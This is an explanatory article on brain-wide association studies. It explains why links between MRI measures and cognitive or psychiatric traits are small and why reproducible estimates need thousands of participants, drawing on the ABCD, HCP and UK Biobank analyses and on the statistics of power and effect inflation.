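# Brain-wide association studies and the sample sizes needed for reproducible links between brain and behaviour

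## What a brain-wide association study is

A brain-wide association study (BWAS) relates differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities, personality or psychiatric symptoms. Researchers scan people with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), give each one a test or questionnaire, and look for brain measures that rise or fall with the scores. They hope to learn which brain features accompany high intelligence or depression, and some hope that scans will one day help to diagnose mental illness. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) analysed data from about 50,000 people. They found that most of the correlations were close to zero and concluded that reproducible results need thousands of participants.

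Their definition of a BWAS is narrower than the name suggests, covering only associations between "common inter-individual variability" in brain structure or function and cognition or psychiatric symptoms. "Inter-individual" means between people. "Common" refers to the ordinary variation found across a population, as opposed to the damage a stroke leaves or the change a drug produces. The phenotype, a term from genetics, is the trait, ability or symptom score that researchers relate to the brain measurements.

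In a hypothetical study of the simplest kind, a laboratory scans the brains of 25 adults for ten minutes each. From each scan, the researchers compute the strength of the connection between a region at the front of the brain and a region at the back. Each person also takes a reasoning test. The researchers plot each person's two numbers as a dot and find that the dots tend to rise from left to right, with a correlation of 0.40. They report that people with a stronger front-to-back connection reason better.

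### What the scanner records

A structural MRI scan is a detailed still picture of the brain's anatomy. Software uses it to trace the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer of grey matter. The inner surface meets the white matter beneath, and the outer surface meets the surrounding fluid. The distance between the two surfaces is the cortical thickness, a few millimetres in most places. The software lays a fine mesh over the cortex and measures the thickness at each point of the mesh, called a vertex. Marek and colleagues used a mesh with 59,412 vertices, so each person's structural scan gave 59,412 thickness values.

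Functional MRI takes less detailed images so that it can scan the whole brain every second or so. It tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes when nerve cells in an area become more or less active, so the signal is an indirect and rather slow measure of brain activity. In a resting-state scan, the person lies still and has no task.

To turn the images into connections, researchers divide the brain into regions and average the signal within each one. Every region then has a single wavy line, its activity over the length of the scan. If the lines of two regions rise and fall together, their correlation is high; if they wander independently, it is near zero. This correlation is the resting-state functional connectivity (RSFC) of the pair, and researchers call the pair an edge. An edge is a statistical relation and does not require a nerve fibre running directly from one region to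 the other. Marek and colleagues used 394 regions, 333 in the cortex and 61 in deeper structures. Each region pairs with 393 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

394 × 393 / 2 = 77,421 edges.

A BWAS involves two different correlations that are easy to confuse. An edge is a correlation over time within one person, and might be 0.31 for the first volunteer and 0.52 for the second. The BWAS correlation is calculated across people, between those edge values and the test scores.

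A session with both kinds of scan therefore gives more than 130,000 features per person. Marek and colleagues used 41 phenotypes, including the total score on a battery of cognitive tests (the NIH Toolbox) and the total score on a questionnaire about children's emotional and behavioural problems (the Child Behavior Checklist). A univariate analysis tests the features one at a time, as the imagined laboratory did with its single edge. A multivariate analysis combines many features in one model that predicts the phenotype.

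### Correlation, significance, power and replication

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For each person, take the distance of the brain measure x from the group average and multiply it by the distance of the test score y from its own average. The product is positive when both lie on the same side of average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Adding up the products and scaling the sum so that it must fall between −1 and 1 gives

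r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For a sense of scale, Scott Marek offered two everyday comparisons, which Bhandari (2022), in *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*, reports: height and weight correlate at about 0.4, altitude and daily temperature at about 0.3.

Squaring r gives the share of variance explained. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.4, a straight-line prediction of weight from height explains 16% of the variance in weight and leaves the other 84%. A correlation of 0.1 explains 1%. "Explained" here does not mean that one variable causes the other.

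The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation in the population were exactly zero. With the imagined laboratory's 25 people, r = 0.40 gives a p-value just under 0.05, the customary threshold for significance. The laboratory tested only one edge. If it had tested all 77,421 at the same threshold, about 3,900 would have been significant on average even if no edge were related to reasoning. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to less than one in a million. Marek and colleagues used one in ten million as their strictest threshold.

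A study can also make the opposite error and miss a link that exists. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will find a true effect significant, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose the true correlation between the front-to-back connection and reasoning is 0.40, as strong as the link between height and weight. A study of 25 people would detect it only about half the time at the 0.05 threshold. If the true correlation is 0.10, the same study would have about 8% power, and reaching 80% would take nearly 800 people.

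Marek and colleagues count an association as replicated when it passes the same significance threshold, with the same sign, in a second, independent sample. Even when an effect is real, two studies with 80% power will both detect it only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and two with 50% power only 25% of the time, so a single failed replication is weak evidence that the first result was false. According to Bhandari, Marek's team took up the subject after finding a significant correlation with cognitive ability in 1,000 children that they could not reproduce in another 1,000.

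### How brain mapping differs

Many of the best-known results of brain imaging come from brain mapping, which studies what a typical brain does, rather than from BWAS. A mapping study might compare activity while people read words with activity while they look at a blank screen. Every participant goes through both conditions, so the researchers can subtract one from the other within each person, which removes much of the variation between brains. The remaining effect is often large and present in nearly everyone.

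Small samples can be enough for other kinds of brain imaging research. Marek and colleagues, who doubt small brain-wide association studies, found that averaging over 25 people gives an accurate picture of how the human brain is typically organised into functional networks. Scanning one person repeatedly can also produce a precise map of that person's brain. They also exempt from their criticism studies of brain lesions and treatments, where something has changed the brain and the effects tend to be larger.

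Suppose the reading study finds that a patch of visual cortex becomes more active in 24 of its 25 participants. This result is solid, but it doesn't show whether the people with the largest increase are also the best readers. Researchers would use a BWAS to test that, and they would need the differences between people that a mapping study averages away. The 25 scans that provided 25 measurements of one effect would provide only one correlation between brain activity and reading ability.

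### Why samples stayed small

The obvious reason is the cost of scanning. An hour of MRI costs about $1,000, so at an hour per person, scanning would cost up to $25,000 for the imagined study and $2 million for a study of 2,000 people. Few laboratories can afford the larger study. For rare psychiatric conditions, there may not be enough patients to recruit, whatever the budget.

Researchers also wrongly assumed that links between brain and behaviour were strong, so they used sample sizes that had worked well for brain mapping. Marek and colleagues give the assumed range as correlations of 0.2 to 0.8. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 30 people would be enough for 80% power, and a sample of 25 or 30 would be reasonable.

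The figure usually cited to show how small the samples were is 23 participants, the median in September 2021 for studies in OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain-imaging data. It is a loose guide, because the archive also holds mapping studies that did not need more participants. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, counted only studies that related brain measures to psychological differences between people. They found 515 published in 2024. About two thirds used MRI, and most of the others recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The median sample was 101 people, or 80 among studies that apparently collected new data. A sample of 80 has adequate power to detect only correlations of roughly 0.30 or above. Only 16% of the papers reported a power calculation, yet 96% reported at least one significant association.

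Psychiatry had its own reasons to pursue such studies. Its diagnoses are based on lists of symptoms, and Cuthbert and Insel (2013), in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, argued that these categories group together patients whose illnesses have different biological causes, which holds back the search for treatments. In 2009 their institution, the US National Institute of Mental Health, therefore began the Research Domain Criteria, a framework for studying mental disorders along dimensions such as fear, reward and working memory, measured in brain and behaviour and ranging from normal to abnormal. The framework was meant for research and did not change clinical diagnosis, but its founders hoped it would eventually provide evidence for revising the diagnostic manuals. More recently, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) included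 a proposal to add biological markers to the profession's diagnostic manual.

### Three large datasets

Marek and colleagues tested how BWAS results change as samples grow from dozens to thousands, which no single laboratory could have done. They could do so because publicly funded consortia had already scanned thousands of people and shared the data.

| Dataset | Participants | Age | Scanners | Resting-state scan per person | Kept for the main connectivity analyses |
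|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 21 US sites, several scanner types | 20 minutes | 3,928 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | 1,200 | 22–35 | one scanner | 60 minutes | 900 |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | one scanner type | 6 minutes | 32,572 |

The ABCD Study supplied the data for most of the analyses. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse and its partners set it up to follow children for ten years from the age of 9 or 10, and according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026) it has kept 95% of them. The 2022 analysis used only the first round of scans. Children often move during scans, which corrupts functional images, so Marek and colleagues required at least eight minutes of nearly motionless data from each child. Only about a third of the cohort remained. The study has since followed the same children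 for longer rather than enrolling more, and the newest release on the ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* page runs to age 17.

The Human Connectome Project chose to collect a lot of data from each person. Its young adult participants each completed four resting runs of about 15 minutes over two days, all on the same custom-built scanner. The sample is no longer growing. The 2025 release, listed on the project's *Latest News* page, contains reprocessed versions of the old scans and no new participants.

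UK Biobank planned to scan 100,000 people because it wanted to study disease. Only a small share of healthy volunteers will develop any one illness, and detecting a moderate rise in risk takes 5,000 to 10,000 cases. The volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, but scanning began only in 2014, so many were older when they were scanned. They are also not a cross-section of the country. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited to the parent study took part. UK Biobank now offers researchers images from all 100,000. Collecting them took 11 years and £62 million, according to pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank charts success of NHS imaging project*, although that sum also paid for scans of the heart, abdomen and bones.

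The three datasets differ in almost every way that might distort a result, including the participants' ages, the scanners and the length of the scan. UK Biobank had scanned about thirty times as many people as the Human Connectome Project, but the Human Connectome Project recorded ten times as much resting activity from each person. All three measured resting-state connectivity and cognitive ability, so Marek and colleagues could check whether the correlations they found in American schoolchildren were a similar size in two quite different groups of adults.

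## How large the links between brain measures and traits are

Most links between brain measures and traits are close to zero. Marek and colleagues took the 3,928 ABCD children who had lain still enough in the scanner and correlated their brain features with 41 phenotypes, which included cognitive and symptom scores and a few demographic and physical measures such as age and body mass index. They tested single vertices and edges, then repeated the analysis with averages over whole regions and over networks of regions. By their count, this gave about 11 million correlations.

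Ignoring the sign, the median correlation was 0.01, and the top 1% were stronger than 0.06. To see which correlations would replicate, the researchers divided the children into two halves of 1,964 each, matched on nine characteristics including age, family income, parents' education and study site. The strongest correlation that replicated was 0.16, between a connectivity measure and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary).

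The table below converts these correlations (r) into variance explained and test points. On a test scaled like an IQ test, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 15 points. Children whose brain measure is one standard deviation above average will on average score r × 15 points above the test's mean.

| | Correlation, ignoring sign | Variance explained | Points on an IQ-type scale |
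|---|---|---|---|
| Median association | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.15 |
| Cut-off for the top 1% | 0.06 | 0.36% | 0.9 |
| Largest that replicated | 0.16 | 2.6% | 2.4 |

Published papers routinely reported correlations of 0.2 or more, according to WashU Medicine, the medical school where Marek works. A correlation of 0.2 explains 4% of the variance, which is more than the best single feature that replicated in the ABCD data explained.

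The observed median correlation of 0.01 is no evidence that the typical brain feature is related to the typical trait. Chance almost never produces a correlation of exactly zero, so a sample of 3,928 would give a median of about 0.011 even if no brain feature were linked to any phenotype. The largest correlations are better evidence. Chance alone would put the cut-off for the top 1% at about 0.04, and the observed 0.06 is clearly higher, so some of the links are real.

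### Checks on the result

The strict screening for head motion removed most of the cohort, which could have made the remaining children more alike. Marek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a looser limit that kept 9,753 children, and the top 1% of correlations again began at about 0.06.

Scanning people during tasks, which might bring out differences in ability better than lying still, did not make the correlations noticeably larger. The ABCD children had also done three tasks in the scanner, which involved remembering recent items, stopping a response at a signal and playing for small rewards. Adding these scans to the resting scans did not change the cut-off for the largest 1% of correlations. For the Human Connectome Project, the researchers used task activation, meaning how much more active a brain area becomes in one condition than in another. They correlated 86 such contrasts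 with 39 behavioural measures in 844 adults, and the correlations were about as large as those for resting connectivity.

One exception was the activation of an attention network during a working memory task, which correlated with cognitive ability at 0.34, explaining about 12% of the variance. But people with higher cognitive ability also did better on the task in the scanner (r = 0.54), so the activation might only have reflected how well they were doing it. When the researchers removed the part of cognitive ability that task accuracy could predict, the correlation fell to 0.14. The correlation for the same network's resting connectivity was 0.11. Adjusting for task accuracy is debatable, because working memory is part of what a cognitive test measures, so the adjustment also removes some of the trait. The true correlation for task activation may lie between 0.14 and 0.34.

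As a last check, Marek and colleagues compared the links between resting connectivity and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, across the three datasets. They repeatedly drew random samples of 900 people from the other two datasets to match the size of the Human Connectome Project sample.

| Samples of 900 people | Median correlation | Cut-off for the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
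| Human Connectome Project | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| ABCD Study | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| UK Biobank | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The distributions were similar even though the participants ranged from 9-year-olds to people in their sixties.

### Why the cut-off is higher with 900 people

The largest 1% of correlations were at least 0.06 in the full ABCD sample and at least 0.11 in samples of 900 from the same children. The difference is mainly due to sampling error, but also arises because the 0.06 figure covers all 41 phenotypes, while the 0.11 figure covers only fluid intelligence, which has stronger links to brain measures than most phenotypes do.

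Every observed correlation is the true correlation plus an error that depends on who happened to be in the sample. For correlations near zero, the standard deviation of this error is about 1/√n. That is 0.016 with 3,928 people and 0.033 with 900. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variances add:

variance of observed correlations = variance of true correlations + 1/n.

If the correlations follow a bell curve centred on zero, the top 1%, ignoring sign, begins 2.58 standard deviations from the centre. A cut-off of 0.06 in the full sample therefore means an observed standard deviation of 0.023, and removing sampling error leaves about 0.017 for the true correlations. Adding the larger sampling error for 900 people gives √(0.017² + 0.033²) = 0.037, so the same true correlations would produce a cut-off of just under 0.10 (2.58 × 0.037) in the smaller sample. Marek and colleagues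 confirmed the pattern by drawing samples from UK Biobank as small as the other two datasets. The correlations spread out to about the widths seen in those datasets.

Much of the agreement between the three datasets comes from sampling error, which is similar in size in all three because they have the same number of people. With 900 people and no true links, the top 1% of correlations would begin at about 0.086 in absolute size, and the median would be 0.022. The UK Biobank figures are barely higher. The comparison does rule out the possibility that correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 are common in adults scanned for an hour on a single machine, because they would have appeared in the Human Connectome Project data.

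### Which traits and scans have stronger links

Marek and colleagues found more robust links for brain function than for brain structure, and for cognitive tests than for mental health questionnaires. When they retested the strongest correlations from one half of the ABCD sample in the other half, correlations with cortical thickness shrank more than those with connectivity, and correlations with psychiatric symptoms shrank more than those with cognitive ability. Models that combined many features showed the same pattern. The researchers suggested that future studies concentrate on functional scans and direct tests of behaviour.

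Differences in measurement reliability don't explain why some links are weaker than others. Cortical thickness measurements are much more repeatable than connectivity measurements, yet thickness has the weaker links. Scores on the symptom questionnaire are about as repeatable as scores on the cognitive tests. A parent's answers could be consistent and still be a poor guide to what is happening in the child's brain, but the ABCD correlations cannot show whether this is why the links with symptoms are weaker.

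Depression shows how weak the links to mental health can be. The meta-analysis *The neuroimaging correlates of depression established across six large-scale datasets* reports no connectivity measure significantly related to the severity of depression after correction for multiple comparisons, although many researchers had come to describe depression as a disorder of brain connectivity. Only two edges (connections between brain regions) were significantly related to predisposition to depression, both involving the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Weaker links may exist, since a strict correction can miss them.

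### Removing the sampling error

A larger sample reduces the error in the observed correlations but never removes it. In *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026) estimated what the correlations would be without that error. They used seven datasets with 52,979 people in total, including the three that Marek and colleagues had used. The other four added more children and young adults, some with psychiatric diagnoses or early psychosis. They ran 63 analyses, which they call studies, each relating one outcome to brain function in one dataset. They published a second account of the same work, *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* (2026).

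The outcomes fell into three groups. Psychological outcomes were cognitive scores, psychiatric symptoms and diagnoses. Physical outcomes were age, sex or gender, and body mass index. Both groups involve differences between people. Task outcomes were changes within a person, such as the difference in brain activity between looking at faces and looking at shapes. These are brain mapping results, not BWAS results, but they are a useful comparison.

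To put everything on one scale, the team used Cohen's d. For two groups, d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A correlation converts to d by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

and for small values this is almost exactly 2r. Halving d therefore gives the correlation. By convention d = 0.2 is a "small" effect. It corresponds to r = 0.10, or 1% of the variance, and d = 0.1 corresponds to r = 0.05, or 0.25%. For the task outcomes, d is the average change divided by how much that change varies from person to person, so it has no equivalent correlation between people.

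The correction relies on the same addition of variances as the comparison between 900 and 3,928 people:

1. For each study, the researchers calculate d at every edge, or at every voxel (a small cube of the brain image) for task activation. They then take the variance of these values across the brain.
2. They treat this observed variance as the sum of the true variance, τ², and the sampling error. When every person goes through both conditions, the error is φ²/n, where φ² is the variance between people. With two groups of n/2 people, each group's average has an error of φ²/(n/2), and together these make 4φ²/n. Correlations, converted to d, count as two-group comparisons.
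3. They plot each study's observed variance against 1/n, or against 4/n for comparisons between people, and fit a straight line. Small studies lie far to the right and high up, and large studies lie near the left edge.
4. The point where the line meets the left edge is the variance that a study with infinitely many people would find. This is the estimate of τ², and each group of outcomes gets its own.
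5. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, 68% of them are smaller than τ and 95% are smaller than 2τ.

The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is about 0.10 for physical outcomes and about 0.04 for psychological ones. Because d is already in units of the standard deviation, φ² is close to 1, so the error variance in a study of 100 people is about 4/100 = 0.04. The observed effects would then have a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.22 for physical outcomes and √(0.0016 + 0.04) = 0.20 for psychological ones. These values are almost the same, although τ differs by a factor of 2.5. With 4,000 people, the observed standard deviations would be 0.105 and 0.05, which are easy to tell apart.

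The method assumes that all outcomes in a group have a similar spread of true effects, even if those effects are in different parts of the brain. It also assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. The effects in 25 of the 63 studies failed a statistical test for that shape, but such tests detect trivial departures when there are thousands of values, and the team judged the fit good enough after inspecting plots. An error in the assumed shape would matter most for the rare, strongest effects.

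### Psychological, physical and task effects

More than 99% of psychological effects were below d = 0.2, and only 1% were above 0.1. For a typical cognitive score or symptom, 99 out of 100 edges had a correlation weaker than 0.05. Physical traits had stronger links, with 32% of effects above d = 0.1 and 5% above 0.2. The team adjusted for each person's average head movement, and the effects were modestly larger without that adjustment.

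| Outcome | What varies | Typical effect, relative to task connectivity | People needed to detect half of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task connectivity | Task against rest, within people | 1 | about 700 |
| Task activation | One condition against another, within people | 0.75 | about 1,500 |
| Physical traits | Differences between people | 0.6 | over 2,000 |
| Psychological traits | Differences between people | 0.24 | over 16,000 |

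The sample sizes are for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, without correction for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction raises them to about 13,000 people for physical traits and 3,500 for task connectivity. The two accounts differ in places. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* gives about 1,000 people for task connectivity and 700 for activation, but connectivity should need fewer people than activation if its effects are larger. It also gives physical effects as about six times as large as psychological ones, which appears to be a ratio of variances, since 2.5 squared is about 6.

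The published totals for physical and psychological traits look too low and are best treated as minimums. A study of 2,000 people has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.063 or more (d = 0.125). Noble and colleagues estimate that fewer than a third of physical effects exceed even d = 0.1, so 2,000 people cannot be enough to detect half of all physical effects at that power. In their distribution, the median physical effect is about d = 0.07, which would require nearly 7,000 people by the standard power formula. The median psychological effect is about d = 0.026, which would require more than 40,000.

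Task effects are easier to detect partly because each person serves as their own comparison. Even at the same d, a study that compares people with one another needs four times as many participants as one that compares two conditions within each person, because its error term is 4φ²/n rather than φ²/n.

The gap between physical and psychological traits is more informative for BWAS, because both kinds of trait vary between people and are studied with the same kinds of scan. Noise in the scans would weaken the links for both, so it cannot by itself explain why symptoms and test scores have weaker links. One possible reason is that age, sex and body mass index are easy to measure accurately and symptoms are not. Another is that psychological traits are actually less related to the strength of any single brain connection.

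### How the two studies compare

Noble and colleagues describe their corrected effects as substantially smaller than earlier uncorrected estimates, such as those of Marek and colleagues. The difference is modest when the comparison is with the full ABCD sample. The top 1% of psychological effects began at r = 0.05 after correction, compared with 0.06 for the top 1% in the uncorrected ABCD data. Removing sampling error from the ABCD figure, as in the calculation for 900 people, lowers it to about 0.044. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the ABCD figure also covers cortical thickness and some physical traits. The correction makes much more difference in smaller samples, such as those of 900 people, where the uncorrected cut-off was 0.09 to 0.12.

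The two results are not independent, because both teams used UK Biobank, the ABCD Study and the Human Connectome Project, and UK Biobank supplied about 40,000 of the 52,979 people. Their agreement is still useful because the teams differed in how they processed the scans, divided the brain into regions and handled head motion. The later study also estimates the true spread of effects, which researchers can use to plan a study of any size, and shows how much weaker the links are for psychological traits than for physical ones.

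Noble and colleagues also simulated planning studies from uncorrected results. They created an artificial population of 10,000 people with 500 brain regions, drawing the true effects from the corrected distributions. In each run, they put an effect size from a first study into the usual power calculation to set the sample size of a second study. Some runs used the average effect from a pilot study of 50 people, which avoids selecting the most impressive result. Even then, a second study with hundreds of people missed at least a quarter of the effects the planner would have expected it to find, except for task connectivity. Studies planned from the corrected distributions found as many effects as expected or more. This is partly because the simulated effects came from those same distributions, but that doesn't explain why planning from pilot studies failed.

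## Why small samples give inflated and contradictory results

The imagined laboratory with 25 volunteers found a correlation of 0.40 between a brain connection and reasoning, while only 1% of the correlations in the ABCD data were stronger than 0.06. Both figures can be published without anyone making a mistake. In a sample of 25, chance can easily turn a true correlation of 0.06 into an observed correlation of 0.40, or about as easily into one of −0.30.

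The standard error measures the typical size of these chance movements. For a correlation it is

SE(r) ≈ (1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1),

where ρ is the true correlation and n is the number of people. When ρ is small, this is close to 1/√n. With 25 people it is 0.20, more than three times a true correlation of 0.06. About four samples in ten would then give a correlation below zero, so two laboratories studying the same connection will often disagree about its direction. Adding people helps slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many.

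Marek and colleagues measured the effect in real data. For each pairing of a scan type with cognitive ability or psychiatric symptoms, they took the brain feature with the strongest correlation in the full ABCD sample and recalculated that correlation in 1,000 random samples of 25 children. The 99% interval was r ± 0.52, as the formula predicts (2.58 × 0.20 ≈ 0.52).

The researchers also looked for two samples of 25 that contradicted each other about the default mode network, a group of regions that are more active at rest than during most tasks. In one sample, the network's connectivity had a significant positive correlation with cognitive ability, and in the other a significant negative one. They picked both from the most extreme of the 1,000 samples, so the pair shows that samples this small can contradict each other, but not how often they do.

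### The sample-size formula

A study has to be large enough for the true correlation to stand out from the sampling error. The calculation is simpler after a transformation,

atanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which leaves small correlations almost unchanged. The transformed value has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is.

A result is significant at p < 0.05 if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value were exactly at that line, half of all studies would fall short. For 80% power, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Writing z_threshold for the 1.96 and z_power for the 0.84, the requirement is

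atanh r × √(n − 3) = z_threshold + z_power,

and solving for n gives

n ≈ ((z_threshold + z_power) / atanh r)² + 3.

Detecting r = 0.06 at p < 0.05 requires (2.80 / 0.0601)² + 3, or about 2,200 people. At the strictest threshold in the 2022 analysis, one in ten million, z_threshold rises to 5.33 and the required sample rises to about 10,500. Marek and colleagues report 2,200 and 9,500. The second figure may differ slightly because they rounded the threshold. The exact Bonferroni threshold for 77,421 edges is 0.05 / 77,421, or about 6.5 in ten million, which gives about 9,400 people.

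Because the formula squares r, a small error in the assumed correlation greatly changes the required sample size. Without sampling error, the cut-off for the top 1% of ABCD correlations is about 0.044 instead of 0.06. Detecting a correlation of 0.044 would take about 4,000 people at p < 0.05 and almost 20,000 at p < 10⁻⁷. The published estimates of 2,200 and 9,500 are therefore low, even for associations near the top 1% cut-off.

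### Magnitude and sign errors

With 25 people, a correlation is significant at p < 0.05 only if it is above about 0.40 or below −0.40. If the true correlation is 0.06, a study of this size has about 6% power, and any significant estimate is more than six times the true size. Because the true correlation is so close to zero, sampling error can also push estimates below −0.40, and about a fifth of the significant results have the wrong sign.

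Gelman and Carlin (2014) named these two errors in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction, and its rate is the share of significant results that have this error. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect's size. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring sign, divided by the size of the true effect.

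The table applies their definitions to a true correlation of 0.06. The last column uses the stricter threshold, and the others use p < 0.05.

| People | Smallest significant correlation | Power | Average significant correlation, ignoring sign | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign | Smallest significant correlation at one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 6% | 0.46 | about 8 | 21% | 0.85 |
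| 100 | 0.20 | 9% | 0.24 | 4 | 6% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 27% | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 77% | 0.07 | 1.15 | almost none | 0.12 |

Sign errors disappear fairly quickly as samples grow, but overestimation persists. When a study of 500 people finds a significant correlation, its direction is almost always right, but the estimate is still nearly twice the true size.

A sample of thousands can have the same problem if the true effect is small relative to its standard error. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and the others 48%. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on the sex ratio at birth suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even a true difference of 1 point would be only 0.3 standard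 errors, much like a correlation of 0.06 in 25 people. The survey would then have had 6% power, and significant results would have overstated the true difference eightfold on average and had the wrong sign 19% of the time.

This calculation requires a guess at the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study. A laboratory that puts its own r = 0.40 into the power formula will conclude that its study was reasonably large.

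*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two error rates help little in designing a study or interpreting its results, and are best used in teaching. It favours reporting either the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or an estimate adjusted for the bias. For example, a brain-wide study of 25 people could not have found a significant correlation below 0.40, so readers have little reason to be impressed if it reports 0.45.

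### Why stricter thresholds make the inflation worse

Correcting for the number of tests removes false positives, but it also raises the correlation required for an edge to be significant. With 100 people, the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.50 at the strictest threshold. An edge with a true correlation of 0.06 would then be significant only if the study overestimated it more than eightfold, which would happen in roughly one study in a million.

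If a correlation passes such a strict threshold in a small sample, most of its size is nearly always due to chance. When other researchers repeat the study, the correlation falls back towards its true value, usually below the threshold. Accordingly, Marek and colleagues found that correcting for multiple tests made associations less likely to replicate. Loosening the threshold in their data reduced inflation and the number of missed associations, but increased false positives and sign errors. Researchers can change the threshold or the sample size, but only a larger sample reduces all of these problems at once.

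If journals prefer significant results, small studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to be published. Teams that use those published effects to plan their own sample size are then likely to recruit too few people.

### Error and replication rates in the ABCD data

Marek and colleagues measured how often studies of different sizes go wrong. They treated an association as real if it was significant in the full ABCD sample, then drew 1,000 smaller samples at each size and counted the errors. Even with 1,000 children, a study missed 75% to 100% of the real associations, depending on the threshold. Half of the associations that were significant at that size were at least twice as large as in the full sample.

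The doubling follows from the significance thresholds. At p < 0.05, a correlation must exceed about 0.031 in a sample of 3,928 children and about 0.062 in a sample of 1,000. The weakest associations that counted as real therefore reached significance in the smaller sample only if it overestimated them about twofold. The error rates are somewhat approximate, because the method counts chance findings in the full sample as real.

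Inflation was still large when the sample was only halved. The strongest 1% of associations in one half of the children (n = 1,964) were overestimated by an average of 0.07, or 78%. This implies that a typical correlation of about 0.09 in one half fell to about 0.02 in the other.

The replication rates were low:

- In samples of fewer than 500, about 5% of significant associations were significant again, with the same sign, in a second sample of the same size.
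- With 1,964 children in each half, the rate was 25%.

These rates are for p < 0.05. The 25% rate with 1,964 people is compatible with 80% power at 2,200 because the two figures cover different associations. The 80% applies to a correlation of 0.06, near the cutoff for the top 1%. The 25% covers every edge or vertex that was significant in the first half, and most of those have much weaker true correlations, or none.

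The distribution of true correlations accounts for most of the gap. With sampling error removed, the ABCD correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.017. If they follow a bell curve, about 12% would be significant in a sample of 1,964, and about 19% of those would be significant again in the second half. For samples of 460, the same calculation gives a replication rate of 5% or 6%. Both replication rates are reasonably close to those observed. Chance alone would give 2.5%, because a true correlation of zero has a 5% probability of being significant the second time and half of those results would have the matching sign. A replication rate of 5% is therefore only a little better than chance.

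### Earlier warnings

Neuroscientists had argued about inflated correlations for more than a decade before 2022. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned results that looked too good. Scans and questionnaires are imperfectly repeatable, so correlations between them above about 0.74 should hardly ever occur. Yet one study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and another had reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

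Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles and asked their authors how they had calculated the correlations. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the trait strongly enough to pass a threshold, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues call this the nonindependence error. Selecting voxels for a high correlation favours those where noise happened to raise it, so the reported correlation is too high even if the link is real.

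Selecting voxels because they correlate with a behavioural score, then reporting the correlation for those same voxels, can produce an impressive result from noise. "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" shows this with simulated experiments on 10 people, with 10,000 voxels and a personality score that were all random noise. The simulation kept the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01, which with only 10 people requires a correlation above 0.7. The average activity of these voxels had a very high correlation with the personality score. The paper also searched 3,315 stocks for ones that fitted the temperature at a weather station in Alaska, and found a set with a correlation of −0.87 over ten trading days.

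Their remedy is to choose the voxels without looking at the trait, for example by anatomy, or to choose them with half of the scanner runs and measure the correlation in the other half. Splitting the runs removes the inflation caused by noise in the scans, but not the inflation caused by chance in who was recruited, because both halves come from the same volunteers.

The article drew angry replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, answered that the usual whole-brain analysis is a single step, a test at every voxel, and is a valid way to find regions related to a trait. In their view, the survey had asked only how researchers made their plots. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought Vul et al. had overstated their argument and that its main points were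 already familiar to the field. Lieberman and his co-authors are right that a properly corrected test can establish that a link exists. But such a test does not make the reported size of the correlation accurate, and these studies had become famous for the size of their correlations.

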